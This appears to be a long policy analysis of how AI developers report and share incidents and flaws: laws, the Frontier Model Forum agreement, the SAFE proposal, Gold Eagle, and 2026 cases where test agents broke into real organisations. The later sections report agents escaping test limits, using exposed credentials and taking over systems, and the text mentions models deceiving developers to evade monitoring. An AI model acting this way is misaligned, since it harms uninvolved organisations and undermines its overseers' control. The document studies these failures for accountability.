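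ANCHOR-CI replaced CIPAC in July 2026, without CIPAC's liability protection. Companies at its meetings can rely on the 2015 Act when they describe an attack or a vulnerability, but not for everything else that might come up. Suppose an AI developer tells several banks that its agents sometimes ignore limits on what they may do, and the banks discuss whether to postpone using them. The conversation might contain no threat indicator, and it involves competitors discussing a business decision they all face. A lawyer could well advise the developer to leave that item off the agenda.

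Newer schemes also depend on the Act. Industry associations wrote in a letter that Gold Eagle, the government's new vulnerability clearinghouse, would be fundamentally at risk if the Act expired (quoted in Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026).

On 12 November 2026, the administration's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes. The task force did not adopt any new protection.

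### What developers must report

Mandatory reporting applies whether or not a company wants to share. The table compares the main duties for AI developers in the European Union, California and New York. The duty in the first row applies once the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems take effect, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. In the second row, the AI Act sets the basic duty for the most capable general-purpose models, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets exact deadlines for companies that sign it.

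| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | European Commission; sometimes fundamental-rights bodies |
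| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Similar harms; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Nobody automatically |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report later | National incident response team and ENISA | Affected users; other national response teams |
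| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | Other officials, if the office chooses; the public, through anonymised annual summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The public, in general terms, through annual reports |

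The EU Code and California's law set different reporting deadlines, but the difference in what triggers a report matters more. Suppose thieves copy a developer's weights and nobody is hurt. A developer that has signed the EU Code must report the theft within five days. Under California's law, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer might never have to report it there, even though the weights could be in use anywhere in the world.

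California's definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. Under its last category, a developer must report when a model deceives it to evade controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This category applies even if nobody is harmed, so it comes closer than any other US provision to requiring reports of near misses.

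None of the laws would generally require a developer to report a jailbreak that it found in its own tests and that nobody had used. The Cyber Resilience Act has the lowest threshold for ordinary software flaws, but even it requires a report only if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability. The Act applies to products with digital elements and the remote services they depend on, which could include an AI coding tool that people install but usually not a chatbot that exists only as a website.

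These duties do not depend much on whether the developer keeps its weights closed. California and New York define a frontier developer mainly by the computing power used to train its models, and the EU's reporting duty for models with systemic risk also binds companies that publish their weights. Closed developers may report more because they can monitor use, so a regulator who only counted reports might conclude that closed models were more dangerous.

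### Where the reports stop

None of the laws in the table requires the agency to pass a report on to other AI developers. California's reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the emergency office has to anonymise and combine the information it publishes each year. These rules should make companies less afraid to report frankly, but they also remove most of what a competitor would need. For example, an annual summary might include the fact that two models deceived their developers, but it won't identify the training method that other developers should avoid.

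The Cyber Resilience Act spreads information furthest because it requires manufacturers to tell affected users about an exploited vulnerability and, where necessary, what they can do about it. A competitor that uses the product will therefore learn of the vulnerability as a customer. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also tell the component's maintainer. As with the CVE rules, the information passes along the supply chain, and nobody has to warn a company whose separate model might have the same weakness.

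These laws can still serve their main purpose, which is to let governments know about serious harm and check that companies respond. A regulator that understands an attack can also publish a warning, whether or not the law requires one. But until it does, a developer could comply with every reporting law without its competitors learning anything about the attack.

US federal law has a similar gap. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires certain operators of essential services to report cyber incidents and ransom payments to the government, which the Congressional Research Service describes as occasional, one-way reporting. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule. The White House began reviewing the text on 1 October 2026 and was still reviewing it in late November.

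### Can a duty to report discourage sharing?

The Frontier Model Forum thinks that badly designed reporting laws could make voluntary sharing worse. It argues that members will rationally share less if joining a sharing group exposes them to reporting requirements. It also warns that broad definitions would make serious incidents hard to pick out from trivial ones, and that short deadlines may produce unreliable reports because companies haven't had time to find the cause.

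The first concern makes sense because many deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. If Google tells Anthropic that criminals have used Claude to disrupt a hospital's computers, the warning may start a deadline for Anthropic, and it leaves a record of when the company knew. Anthropic would probably still want to hear about something that serious. In a less clear case, its lawyers might prefer that Google not share its suspicions.

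The existing laws can have little of this effect, since most of what developers would share falls far short of triggering a reporting duty. The Forum gives no example of a member that withheld information for fear of such a duty. It represents the companies that have to comply, so it also has an interest in keeping the duties narrow. Its warning is more persuasive about future laws that extend to near misses, which it says are generally better suited to voluntary channels.

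The poor record of voluntary channels gives legislators reason to compel reporting, as Congress has already done once. Longpre and colleagues found little sign that AI developers pass flaw reports to competitors, and AIS lost most of its participants even while the law protected them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the responsible Senate committee wanted a voluntary programme in 2015, but by 2022 the government deemed it necessary to compel reports to get a fuller picture of attacks across the country.

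The objection to the deadlines is the easiest of these to answer. The Cyber Resilience Act requires only a warning in the first 24 hours, and the final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a remedy is available. The EU Code also allows an incomplete first report, followed by updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

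To ease companies' fear of self-incrimination, the law needs a firmer separation between learning from incidents and punishing companies for them. The 2015 Act already bars agencies from using the threat indicators that companies share in enforcement against them. Legislators could extend the same rule to near misses and still punish a company that hid a reportable incident. Similarly, the ROOT CAUSE Act, one of several bills in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, would create a national board to find the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability on the basis of its findings. Other developers could then learn what went wrong from a body with no commercial interest.

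## The channels developers can share through

A developer that wants to warn its competitors, and has its lawyers' approval, still has to choose a channel. Six large companies have a private agreement to share such warnings. Another group has proposed a wider exchange for incidents involving AI agents, and the US government runs a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI finds. All three date from 2025 or 2026, so there is little experience of how well they work.

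### An agreement among six companies

The Frontier Model Forum has been responsible for building a channel between developers since it launched in July 2023, but its members did not sign an agreement to share information until March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to settle what the agreement would cover and which legal protections it needed. The signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

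The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission, so a member might describe an attacker's methods. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison fits easily into the Forum's agreement, though it fits badly into the CVE system and the 2015 Act. But the Forum intends the agreement for serious risks to national security and public safety, so a jailbreak that only makes a chatbot abusive probably falls outside it. The prompt injection that Aonan Guan reported might too, because leaked passwords are serious for the companies affected but pose little threat to national security.

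The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all for safety or security. For example, if Google sends Anthropic a prompt that gets Gemini to help with a dangerous virus, Anthropic may try the prompt on Claude, use it to generate training data that teaches Claude to refuse, or monitor for it. Anthropic may not use what it learns about Gemini to plan a competing product. This limit must be hard to enforce, since people can't choose to forget what they have read.

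Only member companies see the information. Meta, Google and OpenAI have published the weights of some models, so the agreement already includes developers of open-weight as well as closed models. Smaller developers get no warnings through it, whether their models are closed or open-weight.

### What the members have shared

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers during its first year, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May, it added that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

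This is the best evidence so far against the strong form of Wong's claim, because competing closed developers are supposed to keep collections of jailbreaks to themselves. The evidence is also compatible with Longpre and colleagues' findings, since they did not study private exchanges.

But the Forum hasn't published how many reports members sent or which members sent them, and it hasn't described any flaw that a warning helped to fix. Since sharing is voluntary, one company could have contributed nearly everything while the others only read it, and the Forum's statements would still be true. The Forum also represents the companies whose cooperation it praises.

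The details of an unfixed jailbreak need to stay secret, but summary statistics would help attackers very little. The Forum could publish the number of reports in each category, the number of members that contributed at least one, and the usual delay between finding a flaw and sharing it. It could also publish how often recipients found the same flaw in their own models. That figure would be especially useful because the economic case for sharing depends heavily on it, and outsiders can only guess at it now.

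The Forum gives more detail about some briefings it held before the agreement. They covered jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and OpenAI's reports on how people misused its models, and the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Closed developers' knowledge did reach their rivals this way, but it was easy to share because Anthropic and OpenAI had decided to make it public anyway.

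The Forum next plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It also wants channels to governments, and a way to distribute tools that are useful for defence but too sensitive to publish. In May it was still working on the expansion.

### Pooling information about copied models

In spring 2026, Bloomberg reported that competing developers had begun to pool information about adversarial distillation. They had much stronger reasons to cooperate on this than on most flaws.

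A developer can send its competitors a list of accounts suspected of copying models without admitting a mistake, because its own model worked as intended. It also gains nothing by letting those accounts copy a rival's model, since the imitation will compete with its products too.

A jailbreak report has neither advantage, because it exposes the sender's own failure and may save a rival from losing customers to the sender. The pooling therefore shows that competitors can organise sharing when they face a common outside threat. It is little evidence of how they treat information that would help a rival and harm their own business.

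Distillation is also a case where closed development encourages sharing. A company that sells access to a secret model has much more to lose from someone copying it through the API than a company that has already published its weights. Wong's claim would predict the opposite, although the shared information protects revenue at least as much as the public.

The Forum's agreement may not have been written with distillation in mind. Its definition of a threat includes unauthorised access to a model, but as with the 2015 Act, it is unclear whether this covers distillation by paying customers. The limits on how shared information can be used are also awkward to apply, because closing a distiller's account usually serves both safety and profit.

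### A proposal for reporting agents' mishaps

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a much wider channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors to the draft. The foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, argues that companies tend to investigate AI incidents internally and keep the lessons to themselves.

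Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal under which members would have to report any incident in which an AI system accessed someone else's system without permission or breached confidential information. They would also have to report certain near misses, and any agent that kept probing a live system after its operator suspected it had no authorisation.

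Consider an agent that a company has told to test its own website. The agent follows a link to another firm's server and starts guessing passwords. The operator notices, but the agent makes several more attempts before anyone stops it, and none succeeds. Under the draft, the company would have to:

- tell the owner of the server as soon as possible
- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days
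- publish a preliminary factual account within 30 days, where appropriate
- provide an update on its remedies within 90 days.

The company would also have to keep the evidence, including the prompts, the agent's record of its actions, and its permissions and credentials. It couldn't avoid the duty by explaining that the agent believed it was in a simulation. California's law probably wouldn't require the company to report this episode, since nobody was hurt and the agent deceived no one.

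Near misses of this kind may be the most valuable part of the proposal. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes this case in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. He argues that when an agent uses access it should never have had, there is no patch to issue or vulnerability identifier to publish. If an agent tests a boundary and fails, nobody outside the company hears about it, even though other companies may be running similar agents.

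SAFE would look for failures that recur across reports and recommend controls against them. The Linux Foundation suggests SAFE might also publish reusable tests, detection rules and machine-readable policies. These would reach companies that had no part in the original incident, and a small developer could apply a detection rule without employing anyone who could investigate an intrusion.

SAFE would also take reports from cloud providers, independent researchers, operators of essential services and companies that deploy models, while the Forum takes them only from developers. The wider reporting matters most for open-weight models, because customers who run them on their own computers can see things the developer can't. Government agencies could join SAFE as observers without control over it.

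### The aviation model

The proposal's backers compare it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others about things that went wrong. Justin Boitano, a vice-president at Nvidia, told Axios that an agent's harness is like a flight recorder. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, so it can record every action the agent takes.

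However, SAFE's members would lack one incentive that pilots have to report. The US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA promptly. SAFE has no safe harbour of its own, so a company that filed a frank report might still face lawsuits or regulatory action over the same event. Confidentiality would offer limited reassurance if a public account had to follow within 30 days, although the words "where appropriate" leave room for delay.

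The flight recorder comparison has another weakness. After a serious crash, public investigators take the recorder, and the airline has no say in what they hear. Under SAFE, the company that ran the agent would hold the logs and decide whether anything in them was reportable. Closed development makes little difference here, because a company running an open-weight model can also keep its logs private. But if an outsider ever obtained the right to see the logs, having preserved them would make it much harder for the company to misrepresent what happened.

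Julien Soriano, who helps run security at Nvidia, told Axios there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to share. He was speaking a week after the announcement, when members could agree without giving anything up. A better test of their willingness will come when a member has to report an incident that none of its customers know about.

### Who has joined, and who hasn't

The alliance had more than 120 members when it proposed SAFE. In October, its members included Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). So the companies that build most of the leading closed models would be outside the exchange unless they joined separately.

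Nvidia's interests may have put off some closed developers. Nvidia says in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* that it is contributing its open models and weights to the alliance. It also sells chips to the people who run such models. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told Tech.eu that the company wanted to "get in front of" the debate in Washington over regulating open and closed models. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* calls open models and weights foundational to secure AI. A closed developer could reasonably hesitate to send reports of its worst mistakes to a group that campaigns for open models.

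SAFE's drafters have tried to address this worry. Its processes are supposed to treat open and proprietary systems equally, and no single vendor or part of the industry would control its findings. Nvidia also handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation about a month after founding it, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*. But Nvidia is still a member, and the alliance still argues for open models.

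When Tech.eu asked why OpenAI was absent, Weatherford replied that several big companies had not signed and that the Linux Foundation had hundreds of applicants to vet. His answer leaves unclear whether OpenAI had applied. He conceded that companies would always ask whether sharing was good for them. OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter that led to the alliance, so they seem to accept at least some of its aims.

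Akrites, another Linux Foundation project, coordinates the repair and disclosure of vulnerabilities in critical open-source software. Its backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so these companies are willing to work with the Linux Foundation and Nvidia on flaws in other people's code. But three of them have not joined the alliance, whose exchange would collect reports about their own agents. They may want to avoid embarrassment, or they may object to the alliance's support for open models. If SAFE became fully separate from the alliance and the same companies still stayed away, embarrassment would be the more likely reason.

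In early September the alliance's website still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so its proposed deadlines bound nobody. The alliance's members may have learned from one another since then, but not under a finished set of SAFE rules that the largest closed developers accepted.

### Gold Eagle and the flood of bug reports

The US government's newest channel has more legal backing but a different purpose. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with other agencies. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains that participation is voluntary and that the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run the clearinghouse with industry.

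The clearinghouse responds to a rise in security reports and to duplication among them. By August the team behind OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, was receiving about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from nine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same bugs. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to spend time recognising each duplicate.

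Gold Eagle checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, a report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure then opens a case in VINCE, the platform CERT/CC already used to handle flaws affecting several vendors. The supplier can prepare a fix there. Gold Eagle is also meant to help decide which fixes are most urgent and get them to the operators of essential services.

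All of this concerns software vulnerabilities that AI discovers, and hardly any of it concerns flaws in AI models. If Claude finds a bug in a hospital's scheduling software, Gold Eagle is an obvious place to report it. An ordinary software bug in an AI company's product could presumably go there too. But there is no obvious place to report a jailbreak of Claude, because there may be nothing to patch. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, companies should continue to report active incidents through existing channels rather than Gold Eagle, and CISA wants traditional vulnerability reports to go directly to VINCE.

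A developer could therefore take part actively in Gold Eagle without telling its competitors anything about its own models. Makers of open models also take part, but the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, did not say which developers were involved, as Reuters reported in *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* (2026). The White House claimed at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to collect vulnerabilities and help deploy patches, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. That claim is hard to judge without figures for how many vulnerabilities it had received or fixed.

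Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that outside experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, quoted a lawyer who warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting vulnerabilities.

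A separate section of the same executive order provides for agencies to identify the most capable models through classified tests and to negotiate voluntary access before release. The government could learn a good deal about dangerous capabilities this way, but other developers may never see the results, which is the kind of silo that Bateman and colleagues warned about.

### An AI center on paper

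CISA invited AI companies to share information well before Gold Eagle. Its January 2025 guide, often called the AI playbook, explains how they can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities to its cyber defence partnership. Unlike Gold Eagle, the playbook focuses on the security of AI systems themselves. However, it only gives instructions for using an existing partnership. A company that follows them depends on CISA to pass the warning on, and in February 2026 the agency was still trying to replace staff it had lost.

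The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a more permanent channel, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security would lead the center, which would spread information about AI security threats among essential services. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. AI developers could use it to compare threats and brief the government, which could then warn hospitals or power companies about problems such as a vulnerability in a model they use.

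Seven months later the center was still only a draft memo. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that several options were under consideration and that he knew of no launch date. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he did not want to duplicate what private companies might already have, and he hoped to get the design right so that industry would not feel the need to create a parallel group later.

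That hope came rather late, because the Forum's members had signed their agreement almost a year earlier and a private body called AI-ISAC had launched in October 2025. AI-ISAC is separate from the government's planned center, and the shared name will probably confuse people looking for somewhere to send a report.

Some experienced people think the government's center is unnecessary. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the Information Technology ISAC (IT-ISAC), whose members are technology companies, argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing or malware. Its members already discuss AI threats in dedicated forums, and the existing centers exchange information through a national council. IT-ISAC adds that nothing prevents the government from sharing any intelligence it has about AI threats now.

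This is a good argument about attackers who use AI. A bank that receives a convincing fake video of its chief executive needs help from bank fraud experts, and the banking ISAC has them. The argument works less well for flaws in the models. A developer that discovers its agents evading their monitoring needs to reach people who train agents, few of whom work at banks. IT-ISAC also has an interest in the outcome, since a new center could compete with it for members and attention.

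Still, an existing ISAC has staff, rules and members who know one another, and a new one would have to build all of this. The government could probably get much of what it wants sooner by asking IT-ISAC to host a group for AI developers. The group would need a way to share information about model flaws privately when IT-ISAC's other members have no reason to see it.

### The task force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult AI companies, operators of essential services, and consumer and religious groups.

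The task force could change the existing channels. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) says that it will review how agencies learn about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks of AI systems. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites reports that the charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI developers to notify the government of such events. A notification duty that included jailbreaks would cover far more events than any current state law does.

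Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, points out that CISA has no visible role in the task force. This omission is strange because CISA helps run Gold Eagle and would be the natural recipient of many reports. If the task force recommends another channel, developers will have another form to fill in and more rules for their lawyers to read.

### Small groups and wide ones

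The table compares the main channels. The entries for SAFE and the government's AI-ISAC describe plans.

| Channel | Who takes part | What goes in | Who sees it, and for what use | What has come out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large developers | Jailbreaks and other flaws, threats, dangerous capabilities | Members only; nine safety and security uses | General claims of improvements, guidance on dual-use prompts; no counts |
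| SAFE (draft of August 2026) | Developers, deployers, cloud providers, researchers and others | Incidents and near misses involving agents | SAFE and affected organisations first; the public later, where appropriate; for learning and better controls | A proposal open for comment |
| Gold Eagle | US agencies, AI developers, essential services | Software vulnerabilities that AI finds | Agencies, suppliers and operators; for checking and patching | White House claim that patching has begun |
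| Government AI-ISAC (as of February 2026) | Probably AI developers, agencies and essential services | AI security threats | Participants; for warnings and defence | A draft memo |
| IT-ISAC | Technology companies | Threats of all kinds, including AI-related ones | Members, and other ISACs through their council; for managing risk | Regular discussion of AI threats |

For reports about flaws in AI models, the Forum has the largest closed developers and SAFE has a wide membership, but none of these channels has both. There is good reason to keep some groups small, because every company that receives a report might leak it. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of doing so, a report that one Forum member sends to the other five has about a 5% chance of leaking. In a group of 120, a report sent to every other member has about a 70% chance. The 1% is invented, but whatever the true figure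 is, the chance of a leak will rise quickly with the number of recipients.

Small groups also make it easier to notice who never contributes. Six security teams can come to know one another fairly well, and a company that only takes will eventually get a reputation for it. Nobody can keep track of who contributes in a group of 120, so the group has to rely on staff who check reports, or on members who contribute because they think it is right.

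Keeping the group small harms everyone outside it. A start-up that trains its own model may have the same flaw as Google and no way to hear about it until criminals find it. Attackers can choose the weakest developer, so if only the strongest ones get warnings, the rest become more attractive targets as the six improve. Membership could also become a commercial advantage, because a bank choosing a supplier might prefer a developer that gets early warnings. Existing members would then have a reason to admit new ones slowly.

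The right size for a sharing group depends on what a company is sharing. A working jailbreak that has no fix should go to the few developers who can test their models against it. A lesson such as "don't give a test agent working credentials" is safe to tell anyone, and is more useful the further it spreads. Many reports contain both kinds of information, so it would probably be best to send the details to a small group first and publish the lesson once its members have defences in place.

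The Forum and SAFE could do this together, but nothing currently connects them. Microsoft belongs to both the Forum and the alliance, but the Forum's agreement restricts sharing to its members, so Microsoft presumably can't forward a competitor's report to SAFE on its own. The Forum would have to decide what to pass on.

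## Who was told about the 2026 agent incidents, and when

In 2026 several AI developers found out that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, mostly during tests of the models' hacking ability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all signed the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement in 2025, so the incidents are a fair test of who is told about a serious failure and how soon.

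The table covers eight cases. Five happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that developers hire to measure their models' hacking abilities. "With the public" means there is no sign of an earlier private warning, and a dash means there is no confirmed date.

| Case | When it happened | Developer learned | Victim learned | Government learned | Other developers learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
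| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Detected the attack itself; heard who was behind it on 20 July | By 16 July (law enforcement, from Hugging Face) | 21 July, with the public | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three organisations (Irregular) | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July; one proved hard to reach | — | 30 July, with the public | 30 July, from Anthropic |
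| Anthropic, fourth case (Irregular) | January | August | By 9 September | — | 9 September, with the public | 9 September, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI (Irregular) | — | 29 July, from Irregular | — | — | With the public | By 5 August, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at the UK AI Security Institute | Detected 28 July (OpenAI's models) | — | — | 28 July; the institute is a government body | With the public | 4 August, from the institute |
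| Meta (Irregular) | — | From Irregular, date unknown | — | — | With the public | 5 August, from the press, then Meta |
| Google (Irregular) | May | — | — | — | With the public | Around 19 September, from the press, then Google |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | — | 10 September | 10 September | — | — |

Accounts of the same event sometimes differ by a day. OpenAI's technical report dates the company's first contact with Hugging Face to 17 July, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Fortune (2026) dates the first press report about Meta to Thursday 6 August, but a news item Willison quotes reported that Meta's spokesperson confirmed the case on Wednesday 5 August. The dates of the Google and Medicare cases are less certain.

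Governments mostly learned of these incidents late or from the news. The Medicare case is the worst, since the Australian government heard only after 84 days that an agent had reached a portal of its public health insurance scheme. Hugging Face did report the intrusion into its systems to law enforcement, but without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not reach the model that carried out most of the breach, because OpenAI never meant to release it. In a letter to Meta on 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure obligations for tests of frontier models.

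The exception is the UK AI Security Institute, which tests developers' models for the British government and had incidents of its own. According to OpenAI, whose models were involved, the institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) summarises the institute's public statement of 4 August, which described unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models against real people and organisations.

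### How OpenAI learned that it was the attacker

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system without identifying who ran it. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own research systems, with no sign yet of a connection to the break-in at Hugging Face. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. This short conversation showed that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI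 doesn't say when Hugging Face found the server's name, so it is unclear whether a more open exchange on 17 July could have revealed the connection three days sooner.

OpenAI went public the day after it made the connection, but there had been a longer delay earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. The same day, agents used Hugging Face users' credentials that were exposed online to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected with the July attack, and doesn't say whether the team noticed the credential use at the time. If the team had noticed and told Hugging Face, the platform would have had more than six weeks' warning that OpenAI's agents were using its customers' credentials.

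On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal system that stores software packages. OpenAI reported a flaw in that system to its maker, JFrog, on 6 July, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

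JFrog heard quickly because telling a supplier about a bug is routine. The public accounts mention no similar warning to other AI developers that agents were finding and exploiting such bugs. Anthropic or Google would probably have cared more about that than about a flaw in one program.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It adds that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise that agents were communicating with one another, or what this meant. One team at OpenAI knew something in May, but the people who could have acted on it or told anybody else apparently didn't.

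Some other victims heard later than Hugging Face did. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the attack, and for a few more accounts in other tests. Two weeks after the attack ended, OpenAI was still notifying the owners of those services. The technical report identifies one affected company only as "Organization 1".

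### What Irregular told its clients

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on Thursday 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By Friday 24 July it had identified three incidents, all in tests that Irregular had built. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations that its models had broken into. By the time of its announcement on Thursday 30 July, it had reached only two of them, neither of which had noticed anything. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations.

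Irregular then told OpenAI, on Wednesday 29 July, that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet in Irregular's tests. The warning passed from one closed developer to another in two days, but through a contractor they happened to share.

Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, but seems not to have said when. It confirmed the case only after Mann reported it in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Google also confirmed its incident after a press report, in September, though the test in which it occurred took place in May.

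Irregular has told the public much less than it told OpenAI. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that the company declined in early August to say whether other clients were affected. Later that month Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, and said it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly first.

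That explanation is hard to reconcile with Google's case. In August, more than a month before Google confirmed anything, ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reported that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer. Irregular may not have known about Google's case yet, which would mean its review had missed an incident in its own tests. Or it may have known but not counted Google as a relevant customer, perhaps because the incident had a different cause.

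Irregular's account doesn't give the total number of incidents or any dates on which it notified anybody. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The Record compared the account unfavourably with the UK institute's report, which specified the models, the number of incidents and the times of detection. The Record is a little unfair in reporting that Irregular didn't say whether it had notified affected third parties. Irregular says that it ensured they were notified, but not when or by whom.

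Irregular disclosed that it had invented a company for one test without noticing that the name matched a real domain, and that models from several of its customers attacked that domain. Models from competing developers therefore broke into the same organisation, which had never agreed to take part, and each developer could see only its own model's records.

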